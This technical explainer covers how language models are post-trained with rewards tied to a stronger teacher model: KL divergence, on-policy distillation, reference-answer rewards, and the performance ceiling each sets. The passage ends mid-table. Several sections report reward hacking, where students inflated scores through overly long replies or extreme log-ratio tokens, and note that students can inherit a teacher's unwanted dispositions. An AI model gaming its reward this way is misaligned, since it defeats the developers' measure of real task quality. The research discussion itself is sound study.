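# Rewarding a model for matching a stronger model, and the ceiling this sets

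## What it means to reward a model for matching a stronger one

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions, writes working programs and declines dangerous requests. Much of post-training now relies on a second, stronger model. Developers reward the model being trained for writing what the stronger model would write, or for writing something the stronger model rates highly. This reward may limit how good the model can become, and it may pass on the stronger model's mistakes and values.

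The stronger model is the *teacher* and the model in training is the *student*. A teacher need not be larger than its student or better at everything. In several 2026 systems, the teachers started as the same model as the student and then had further training in one field. An *anchored reward* is any reward that developers compute from a teacher's outputs, probabilities or verdicts. The main alternative is a *verifier*, which checks correctness independently of the teacher, for example with a program's unit tests or the known answer to a math problem.

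### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before that token.

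Developers can change these probabilities in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example text, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next at each position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a grader gives it a numerical score, called the *reward*. Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a *policy*, which means any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a situation. Here the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

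A model trained on example text gets guidance at every token, but in contexts that somebody else wrote. A model trained with a reward is graded on its own writing, mistakes included, but often gets only a single number for an answer thousands of tokens long. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student model that answers an arithmetic question with 21. The reward shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the student mistook the order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

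### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

To reward resemblance, developers need a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. Let T(x) be the probability that the teacher gives to token x after some text, and S(x) the probability that the student gives it. *Forward KL* weights the disagreements by the teacher's probabilities:

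$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)=\sum_x T(x)\,\ln\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}$$

*Reverse KL* weights them by the student's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)=\sum_x S(x)\,\ln\frac{S(x)}{T(x)}$$

Both are zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the text so far is "The coin came up" and only two tokens can follow, "heads" and "tails". The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5. The student gives "heads" 0.9 and "tails" 0.1. Then

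$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.294+0.805=0.511$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368$$

The gap between the two directions widens as the student neglects "tails" further, while the teacher stays at 0.5 for each:

| Student's "heads" / "tails" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
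| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 / 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for a token the teacher still uses falls to zero. Reverse KL levels off, because a token the student never writes has no weight in the sum. Minimising forward KL therefore pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, whereas reverse KL mainly penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. Lambert calls the forward direction mass-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. The choice matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng (2026) write in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two directions then favour different approximations.

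### Distillation, off-policy and on-policy

*Distillation* means training a student model to match a teacher model. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015. They used the teacher's full set of probabilities as the target because it also shows how the teacher ranks the alternatives to its first choice. Lambert observes that people now also use the word more loosely, for training a weaker model on any text that a stronger one wrote.

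In *off-policy distillation*, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student learns from the answers by supervised fine-tuning. This amounts to minimising forward KL, as *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) states. Fine-tuning lowers the average of −ln S(x) over tokens that the teacher chose. That average equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which measures how widely the teacher spreads its choices. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so only the forward KL can fall.

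The method's weakness is that the student trains on text from the stronger model but in use has to continue from its own output. An early mistake can lead it into a context that the training examples didn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer instead of the teacher. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given to each token. In the simplest version, the reward for a token is ln T(x) − ln S(x). In the coin example, "heads" gets a reward of ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and "tails" gets ln(0.5/0.1), or +1.61. The student writes "heads" nine times in ten, so its average reward is −0.37, which is the reverse KL with the sign changed. Raising this average therefore lowers the reverse KL. The average cannot rise above zero, which it reaches when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

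Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning resembles playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Off-policy distillation resembles watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation resembles playing your own games while a strong player grades every move.

Alibaba was an early large-scale user of this method. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the smaller Qwen3 models first learn from text written by larger models, then write their own answers while one of two larger Qwen3 models supplies the target probabilities. Thinking Machines reproduced the method at small scale and also used it to recover a skill that a model had partly lost. After its researchers trained the model on internal company documents, the model's score on an instruction-following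 test fell from 85% to 79%. They then distilled from its earlier version, which raised the score to 83% without loss of the new knowledge.

Most of the systems that followed use several teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi distilled the skills of separate teachers for search, coding, mathematics, safety and other fields into one student. Xiaomi had found that improving one skill by further training tended to damage others. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using on-policy distillation as the last stage of training, with the model's own checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had eroded. DeepSeek replaced a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, using more than ten teachers according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

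These recipes differ in whether the teacher is the only source of reward. By default, the MiMo developers also reward outcomes, such as a correct final answer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling from seven specialist teachers with verifier rewards deliberately switched off. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe with twelve specialists in which the reverse KL to the teacher is the entire objective.

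### Why developers anchor rewards to a teacher

Many tasks have no verifier, since no unit test can settle whether a summary is fair or a refusal tactful. The Qwen3 developers used three kinds of reward for general skills, and only one relied on mechanical checks. That one used fixed rules to check things like format. For other tasks, they supplied a fixed *reference answer*, and an older Qwen model compared the student's answer with it. For the remaining open-ended questions, they trained a reward model, a network that scores answers, on human preferences.

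Human judgement could fill the gap, but it is much more expensive. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from 1 dollar to 10 or more, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least 100,000 dollars with human labels and less than 1,000 with AI labels. He also reports a rule of thumb among practitioners that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. A larger sample reduces noise because it differs from label to label, but more labels from the same model don't reduce bias, which recurs in every label.

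A teacher's token probabilities also provide a dense training signal. According to Thinking Machines, an outcome reward supplies a roughly fixed amount of information per answer, whereas a teacher that grades every token supplies an amount that grows with the answer's length. Its researchers measured the difference by training a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilling the result back into the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached the same level in fewer than ten. They report that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because producing the teacher required the 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines interprets reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy that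 the search has already found.

### Three questions about the ceiling

The *ceiling* of an objective is the best performance that the objective allows. One can often work out mathematically from the objective whether an anchored reward has its ceiling at the teacher's level. The performance a training run reaches is separate from the ceiling and depends on the student's size, the length of training and the stability of the process. A benchmark score measures performance on one set of questions, marked in one way.

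An experiment on Qwen3 shows why the first two questions need separate answers. Yang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The two larger models that served as teachers for the small Qwen3 models scored 81.4% and 85.7%. Reinforcement learning had the higher ceiling, because a reward for correct answers allows a perfect score, but it reached a lower score with about ten times the GPU time. The distilled student scored below both larger models, so its result is only weak evidence of where its ceiling lay.

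A stronger teacher can leave the student worse off. *MOPD* (2026) reports an experiment in which a stronger model with different writing habits replaced a mathematics teacher that shared the student's origin. Training became progressively less stable, and in one variant the student collapsed after about 18 steps.

Benchmark scores can be ambiguous evidence that a student has surpassed its teacher. After distillation, the MiMo student scored 94.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.9% for its best teacher, and 84.4% on another mathematics contest, compared with 82.6%. It trailed the best teacher on a web-browsing test, 45.4% to 51.7%, and on creative writing, 86.2% to 90.1%. One AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the student's 0.2-point lead there is a small fraction of a question. Even the cause of a large lead would be uncertain, because the default MiMo recipe adds outcome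 rewards to the teacher's signal.

A high score for matching a stronger model can also hide losses on tasks the score doesn't cover. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a small student fine-tuned on text from larger specialists recovered 99.3% of the specialists' gain on the tasks they taught, but lost 14.8 points on tasks outside that training.

### What depends on the answers

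If a student cannot surpass its teacher, anchored rewards can spread existing skills to cheaper models and combine the skills of several specialists, but any advance in capability beyond the best teacher has to come from elsewhere. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who, as Lambert notes, have no stronger model to distil from. The MiMo developers propose a cycle in which specialised reinforcement learning turns the distilled student into a better set of teachers, which then train the next student. How far this cycle can raise capability depends on which of its steps add something the previous teachers lacked.

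The same question matters for safety because it affects what a developer can infer about a student from tests of its teacher. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". A student can therefore earn this kind of reward by copying the teacher's errors or unwanted dispositions.

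Developers already rely on distillation to train safe behaviour into their products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts using tools) and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher grades the student's answer. How safe the final model is then depends on how much of the alignment expert's behaviour the student learns, and on whether it still behaves that way in agentic tasks, which the other expert graded.

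## Rewards that compare an answer with the stronger model's answer

The simplest anchored reward compares each student attempt with a reference answer that the teacher wrote in advance. Developers can use any teacher whose output they can obtain, because they don't need its token probabilities. The ceiling depends on the rule for comparing the two answers.

Suppose a student model is captioning a picture, and there are 20 facts about the picture that a caption could state. The teacher's reference caption makes five claims, and one is false because it calls a red door blue. The table compares three captions the student might write.

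| Student's caption | True facts | False facts | Overlap with reference | Judged against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | tie |
| Copy with the door corrected | 5 | 0 | 0.80 | win |
| Everything in the picture | 20 | 0 | 0.32 | win |

The overlap score is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the student's facts that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's facts that appear in the student's caption. The last column assumes a judge that sees the picture and makes no mistakes.

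### Rewards for resembling the reference

Several older measures of text quality count shared words. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in an answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. CIDEr, a measure for captions, gives more weight to distinctive phrases. When developers use one of these as a reward, a copy of the reference gets the highest score. In the example, correcting the door lowers the student's reward by 0.20 and describing the whole picture lowers it by 0.68, so a fully optimised student would describe the door as blue and leave out most of the picture. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a caption maximises an imitation reward when it contains the same set of facts as the reference, errors included.

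A low ceiling has little effect on a student model that is still far below it. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that models trained with BLEU as the reward performed about as well on four benchmarks as models trained by supervised fine-tuning or with a learned reward model. It also reports that BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, probably because two equivalent expressions can share few words.

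A later comparison was less favourable to BLEU. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 prompts with references written by GPT-4o-mini. The untrained model averaged 9.6 on five instruction-following benchmarks. Training with BLEU as the reward raised this to 23.8, but plain fine-tuning on the same number of references reached 26.7, and training with a learned reward model reached 28.8. Random rewards produced only 11.0, so the student did learn something from being rewarded for word overlap.

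Overlap and quality can also move in opposite directions. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a reward that included ROUGE-L, and compared learning only from above-average answers, only from below-average answers, and from both. On one dataset, the three variants scored 0.147, 0.194 and 0.186 for overlap, but an AI judge ranked them in the reverse order, with scores of 0.783, 0.544 and 0.649. On their other dataset, the variant with the most overlap again had the lowest score from the judge.

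Some methods replace word overlap with the student's own probabilities. The student writes out its reasoning, and the reward is higher the more probable that reasoning makes the reference answer. The maximum is a probability of 1, at which the student would always write the reference exactly. The student can therefore reason however it likes but has to end at the teacher's answer. This restriction is harmless when the reference is a correct number with only one or two ways to write it. For a long caption, the optimum is a word-for-word copy, including the blue door. According to Jiang and colleagues, the two main methods of this kind, VeriFree and RLPR, had been tried only on answers of about ten words. In their own test on open-ended prompts, training with the RLPR reward scored 27.5, just above plain fine-tuning.

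Their alternative compares less of the text. A language model extracts keywords from the reference, about 15% of its words, and writes small programs that check properties such as length and formatting. The content score reaches its maximum when the answer contains the reference's keywords in the same order and number. This reward gave the best average in the comparison, 31.1. The student can word the rest differently and even improve on the reference, but the improvement doesn't raise its reward. If "blue door" is among the keywords, repeating that mistake still raises the student's score.

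### Rewards for beating the reference

A judge model can instead compare the two answers and give the student a reward of 1 if its answer is better and 0 if it is worse. This removes the penalty for correcting the teacher. In the example, the corrected caption and the complete caption both win and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't encourage the student to go from five true facts to twenty.

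Most of these systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the problem worse. The student writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so training reinforces only above-average answers. Once every answer in a group beats the reference, each has a reward of 1 and the average is also 1. The subtraction then leaves zero for every answer, and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

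The quality of the reference therefore determines when learning stops. *Writing-RL* (2025) tested references from several models in training for long-form writing. With weak references, including ones the student had written itself, rewards rose quickly and then progress stopped. A very strong reference causes the opposite failure. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models to research a question on the web and write a report. It first scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 for a loss, tie or win against a teacher's report. The student lost nearly every time, so almost all its rewards were zero and gave it almost no signal to learn from.

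Developers can try to use references slightly better than what the student can currently produce. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded replies, and the team used those graded 3 out of 5 as references. The student earned a point only for beating the reference. Before training, the team discarded prompts on which the student already won reliably. A fixed set of references still becomes easier to beat as the student improves, which is one reason to replace or remove them during training.

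The same project measured whether using a reference answer protects against *reward hacking*, in which a student raises its reward without getting better at the task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. It had learned to favour length too strongly, because the preferred answers in its training data were usually the longer ones. When the chatbot trained on the raw score, hacking began after about 3,000 samples, as the reward rose sharply and the replies became very long. When the reward was instead WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference, hacking began after about 4,000 samples.

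The reference delayed the failure by about a third but didn't prevent it. This makes sense because the same reward model still compared the answers and still scored longer ones higher. A judge's biases affect the reward whatever reference it uses. The team's own judge, a language model trained to reason about which of two answers is better, gave steadier results in the same kind of training.

### References that only set the scale

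After the failure of win, tie and loss, Xie and colleagues used the reference to calibrate a finer score. They had already found that a judge without a reference was too generous, giving a score of about 1 in roughly half of all cases. In the final design, the judge reads the student's report and a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 side by side and scores both against a list of criteria. If J is the judge's total for a report, between 0 and 1, the student's relative score is

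$$\text{score}=\frac{J(\text{student})}{J(\text{student})+J(\text{reference})}$$

This ratio keeps rising as the student's report improves, even after the report surpasses the reference, so the ratio's optimum is the best report the judge can recognise. The developers then converted the ratio into five reward levels, which moved the optimum. The table shows the result when the judge gives the reference a score of 0.8.

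| Judge's score for the student | Relative score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The reward stops growing once the student's answers are as good as Claude's. Judges are noisy, so a student still gains a little by aiming higher, because its answers are then judged worse than Claude's less often. A separate term rewards reports whose citations support their claims, and a student that matches Claude can still earn more by improving its citations.

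The reference answer can also change the group average that GRPO compares each answer with. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes adding the reference to the group. Suppose two student answers earn 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so training would reinforce the second. Adding a reference that earns 0.9 raises the average to 0.5, which puts both student answers below average. This makes the standard stricter but doesn't change which possible answer has the highest reward.

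Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, give a bonus for beating a stronger model's score. Their student learns to follow instructions that contain many constraints. For single-turn tasks, the main score is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies, which programs can check. The stronger model answers the same prompt and receives a score in the same way. The bonus is

$$\text{bonus}=\max(0,\ \text{own score}-\text{stronger model's score})$$

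Suppose the stronger model satisfies six of ten constraints. A student that satisfies five gets 0.5 and no bonus. With seven it gets 0.7 plus a bonus of 0.1, and with all ten it gets 1.0 plus 0.4. Each further constraint is worth twice as much once the student has passed the stronger model. If the stronger model satisfies all ten, the bonus disappears, but the student still does best by satisfying all ten. The ceiling of these two terms is a perfect score on the task, whatever the stronger model achieves. (The full reward also has a term for reasoning, which a judge scores against a reference.)

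The bonus made little difference. Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with and without it. On MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, the bonus raised the largest model's score from 55.0 to 57.7 but lowered the mid-sized model's from 47.1 to 46.4. On the team's own test, the largest model's rate of fully correct answers fell from 55.1% to 54.5%.

### References that suggest what to check

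There is no complete list of facts that a program could check a caption against. VCap's reward uses the reference caption as a partial list of things to look for, which is meant to let the student do better than the reference. A separate, frozen model receives the picture, the reference and the student's caption. It looks for facts in the reference that the student left out and for contradictions between the two captions, then checks each apparent problem against the picture. If the reference wrongly calls a red door blue, a student that calls it red loses nothing. The frozen model scores the student's caption from 0 to 10 on correctness, completeness and writing quality, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with little weight on writing quality.

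Lu and colleagues use an idealised calculation to find the optimum. Let the picture hold N facts, of which the student correctly states c. The reference lists m true facts, drawn at random from the N. The student passes the completeness test if its caption contains all m of them. The first reference fact is among the student's with probability c/N. If it is, c − 1 of the student's facts remain among the N − 1 not yet drawn, so the second matches with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing through all m facts gives

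$$P_{\text{complete}}=\frac{c}{N}\cdot\frac{c-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{c-m+1}{N-m+1}$$

If there are 20 true facts to state about a picture, and a student must include all five that are in the reference, a student that states ten at random passes with probability 0.016. With 15 facts the probability is 0.19, and with all 20 it is 1. Stating more facts improves the student's chances because it can't see which five are in the reference.

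If one of the five reference facts is false and the picture rules it out, m falls to four and the probabilities become 0.043, 0.28 and 1. The weaker reference changes how steeply the reward rises, but the optimum is still 20 facts. With five reference facts, a single false claim has a 0.75 probability of going undetected because it concerns something the reference doesn't cover. Two false claims both go undetected with probability 0.55. The student always does best by making no false claims. In this model, the ceiling is therefore a complete and accurate caption, even if every reference is short.

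The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in two rounds, each starting from the original model. The original model wrote the references for the first round, and the model trained in that round wrote the references for the second. The table gives average scores on two caption benchmarks, including first-round runs in which the reward model was not given the picture or the reference.

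| Model | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.91 | 69.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.36 | 73.18 |
| VCap, first round | 81.52 | 73.32 |
| First round, reward without picture | 81.04 | 71.66 |
| First round, reward without reference | 77.65 | 69.52 |
| VCap, second round | 83.53 | 73.67 |

The final student, VCap, beat GPT-5.4 on both averages, by 2.2 and 0.5 points. People who compared captions of 500 pictures also preferred VCap, giving it an average rank of 2.27 among five models, against 3.58 for GPT-5.4. They confirmed 494 errors in VCap's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's. VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, about four times as long as GPT-5.4's.

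However, the student itself wrote the first references before training, so GPT-5.4 wasn't the teacher. The experiment therefore shows a student surpassing the writer of its references, but it doesn't show one surpassing the model that checked its captions.

### How VCap moves the ceiling to the checker

The calculation assumes that references mention facts at random and that the checker is reliable. But caption writers favor conspicuous facts, and mention the person in the foreground before the vent on the roof. Suppose that every reference draws its five facts from the ten most conspicuous in the picture. A student that states those ten will pass the completeness test every time, although the formula gives it a 0.016 probability of passing. The reference then adds no reward for stating the other ten facts, so the ceiling for completeness falls from 20 facts to ten.

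VCap's set-up makes such a pattern likely. A model that writes its own references will tend to omit what it usually overlooks. The reward model's instructions also tell it to pay more attention to conspicuous content than to background detail. They also ask it to judge whether the caption covers everything in the picture, so it may detect something that both the caption and the reference omit. In that case, the student is learning from the reward model's own assessment of the picture rather than from the reference.

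A similar problem arises when the student and the reference make the same error. If both call the red door blue, comparing the captions reveals no contradiction, so the reward model will catch the error only if it still checks the claim against the picture, as instructed. Shared errors should be common when the student and the model that wrote the references started as the same model.

The runs with parts of the reward removed also fit the theory poorly. A reward model that isn't given the picture can't distinguish a true addition from an invented one, so the theory gives no reason to expect a student to surpass its references. Yet the runs without the picture in the reward kept 87% of the first-round gain on CapMAS and 60% on DecapBench. Much of the improvement must come from something other than checking against the picture, perhaps a general preference for detailed captions. Removing the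 reference eliminated nearly all the gain, which supports the claim that the reward model needs a list of things to look for.

Direct evidence shows that checking is unreliable. In the study with 500 pictures, a judge model flagged 7,099 apparent contradictions between captions and pictures, and people confirmed 3,101 (44%). VCap's reward agreed with people about which of two captions was better 61.1% of the time, counting ties as agreement, where guessing would give about 50%. On one video benchmark, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 71.3% after the first round. The rate of claims that contradicted the video also rose, from 11.8% to 14.0%, even though the objective's optimum is zero false claims. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise in contradictions to longer captions, which offer more chances to be wrong.

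An imperfect checker also sets a ceiling. If it can't make out two of the 20 facts in a picture, it can't confirm that the student omitted them, so a caption with the other 18 gets the full reward. If it sees a red door as blue, the student gets the most reward by calling the door blue. Lu and colleagues object to rewards that rely on a judge model alone for this reason, since the judge can't penalise what it can't perceive. The objection also applies to VCap, because it too relies on a model to inspect the picture.

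## Rewards from the teacher's token probabilities

Developers with access to a teacher's token probabilities can grade any text the student writes without a reference answer or a fact-checking model. The reward's formula determines the ceiling, which in standard on-policy distillation is the teacher. A small change to the formula moves the optimum past the teacher, but the new optimum isn't always better.

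### One step of on-policy distillation

A training step starts with the student answering a batch of prompts. The teacher then processes the answers in a single pass, without writing anything, and the software computes the log-ratio ln T(x) − ln S(x) for each token. This log-ratio is the token's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. In the earlier coin example, "heads" has an advantage of −0.59 and becomes less likely, while "tails" has an advantage of +1.61 and becomes more likely.

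This leaves out each token's effect on the tokens that follow. An exact calculation would also credit a token with the log-ratios of all later tokens. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact version but trains with the simpler one. Thinking Machines also trains with the simpler version, and found no benefit from counting later tokens.

Thinking Machines illustrates the grading with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, heavily penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not meaningfully penalize the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The reward thus depends on how the teacher would continue the student's text, and only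 indirectly on whether the answer is right.

### Why the optimum is the teacher

Let y be a whole answer, and let E stand for the average over answers that the student writes. The quantity that training maximises is the reverse KL with its sign changed:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\ln T(y)-\ln S(y)\right]$$

Now take any third model R, called the *reference model*. Subtracting ln R(y) from the first term and adding it back in the second changes nothing in total, but it splits the expression into two familiar parts:

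$$-\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\ln\frac{T(y)}{R(y)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$$

Reinforcement learning on language models often maximises the average reward minus β times KL(S‖R), a penalty that keeps the student S close to a frozen reference model R. On-policy distillation is the special case in which β is 1 and the reward for an answer y is ln(T(y)/R(y)), where T is the teacher. The reward is positive if the teacher is more likely than the reference model to write the answer.

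The reward alone would push the student towards whichever answer has the largest ratio of T to R. The penalty, at equal weight, cancels this pull exactly when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and the whole expression then reaches its maximum of zero. R cancels, so its choice doesn't affect this optimum. The simpler per-token version has the same optimum, since every advantage is zero once the two models agree at every position. A fully optimised student therefore makes the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does, and a student that starts out better than its teacher gets worse.

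Rewarding the student with the teacher's log-probability alone would lead somewhere else. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that minimising reverse KL amounts to maximising the teacher's average log-probability plus the student's entropy, the spread of its choices. Without the entropy term, the best strategy is always to write the teacher's single most likely answer. Suppose the teacher writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

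| Student | Average ln T | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher's probabilities | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always writes A | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |

The student that always writes A does better on the first column, and the copy does better on the sum. Always writing A raises accuracy from 60% to 100% if A is correct, but lowers it from 30% to zero if B is correct. The most likely answer can also be unusually short, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many numbers below one.

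### Moving the optimum past the teacher

Yang and colleagues generalise the objective by multiplying the reward by a number λ while leaving the penalty as it is:

$$J_\lambda(S)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\ln\frac{T(y)}{R(y)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,R)$$

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms gives

$$J_\lambda(S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\left[\lambda\ln T(y)+(1-\lambda)\ln R(y)-\ln S(y)\right]$$

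The first two terms are the logarithm of T(y)^λ R(y)^(1−λ). To turn this product into a set of probabilities, divide it by its sum over all possible answers, Z:

$$M(y)=\frac{T(y)^{\lambda}\,R(y)^{1-\lambda}}{Z},\qquad J_\lambda(S)=\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M)$$

The student has no influence on Z, so the best it can do is bring the KL divergence to zero by matching M. *GFD-OPD* (2026), a paper mainly about diffusion models, gives this short proof. Scaling the reward is therefore the same as ordinary distillation from an imaginary teacher M. With λ at 0 the imaginary teacher is the reference model, and with λ at 1 it is the real teacher. Between 0 and 1 it lies between the two, and above 1 it lies beyond the teacher, on the side away from the reference model. Yang and colleagues call the general method G-OPD and the version with λ above 1, or *reward extrapolation*, ExOPD. In training, as *ErrOPD*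 (2026) sets out, the only change is an extra term in each token's advantage:

$$\text{advantage}=\ln\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}+(\lambda-1)\ln\frac{T(x)}{R(x)}$$

The effect on a single token is easiest to compute with odds, meaning the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else. Treat all other tokens as one alternative. The odds at the new optimum are then the teacher's odds times a correction:

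$$\text{odds}_M=\text{odds}_T\times\left(\frac{\text{odds}_T}{\text{odds}_R}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

A good token might have a probability of 0.80 under the teacher and 0.50 under the reference model, so its odds are 4 and 1. At λ = 1.25 the new odds are 4 × 4^0.25, or 5.66, which is a probability of 0.85. The table adds three kinds of error.

| Token | Reference | Teacher | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
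|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good token | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Error the teacher picked up | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Error both models share | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Error the teacher partly unlearned | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Extrapolation extends every change from the reference model to the teacher, whether or not it was an improvement. If the teacher makes an error more often than the reference model does, the student at the new optimum makes it even more often. At λ = 2, the student would make the newly acquired error more than half the time, although the teacher makes it less than a third of the time.

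There is a theoretical reason to expect good changes to outweigh bad ones. Suppose the teacher came from the reference model by reinforcement learning with some reward r and penalty weight β, and training reached its optimum. A standard result then gives the teacher's probabilities as

$$T(y)\propto R(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Up to a constant, ln T(y)/R(y) is then r(y)/β, the reward that trained the teacher. Substituting this into the formula for M gives

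$$M(y)\propto R(y)\,e^{\,\lambda r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the model that the same reinforcement learning would have produced with a penalty of β/λ instead of β, which is 20% weaker at λ = 1.25. The new optimum earns at least as much of the original reward as the teacher does. If that reward came from a verifier, the teacher's level is no longer the ceiling.

Real teachers only roughly meet these conditions. Yang and colleagues trained their teachers without a KL penalty and for a fixed number of steps, so the log-ratio between teacher and reference model is at best an approximation of the reward.

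### The ExOPD experiments

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. They created two teachers by training one copy with reinforcement learning on 57,000 difficult mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The original model was both the student and the reference model, and distillation took 50 steps. For mathematics, they averaged accuracy over two years of the AIME and two rounds of HMMT, both mathematics competitions, with 32 sampled answers to each problem. For code, they used three benchmarks.

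With λ between 0 and 1, the student's accuracy and answer length were between the original model's and the teacher's, and both rose with λ. At λ = 1, the student closely matched the teacher, as expected from the formula. At λ = 1.25, it averaged 48.0% in mathematics, compared with 46.0% for the teacher, 46.5% for standard distillation and 15.4% for the original model.

At λ = 1.5, training became less stable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student hacks the log-ratio reward by favouring the few tokens with extreme ratios, some of which are extreme only because of bias. Answers also got longer as λ increased, possibly because the log-ratio tends to reward longer answers.

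A student might beat its teacher only because the teacher stopped training too early. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its average rose to 46.9%, still below the 48.0% that ExOPD reached in 50 steps. They also repeated the experiment with teachers trained for 1,200 steps. The table shows the averages.

| Setting | Teacher | Standard distillation | ExOPD |
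|---|---|---|---|
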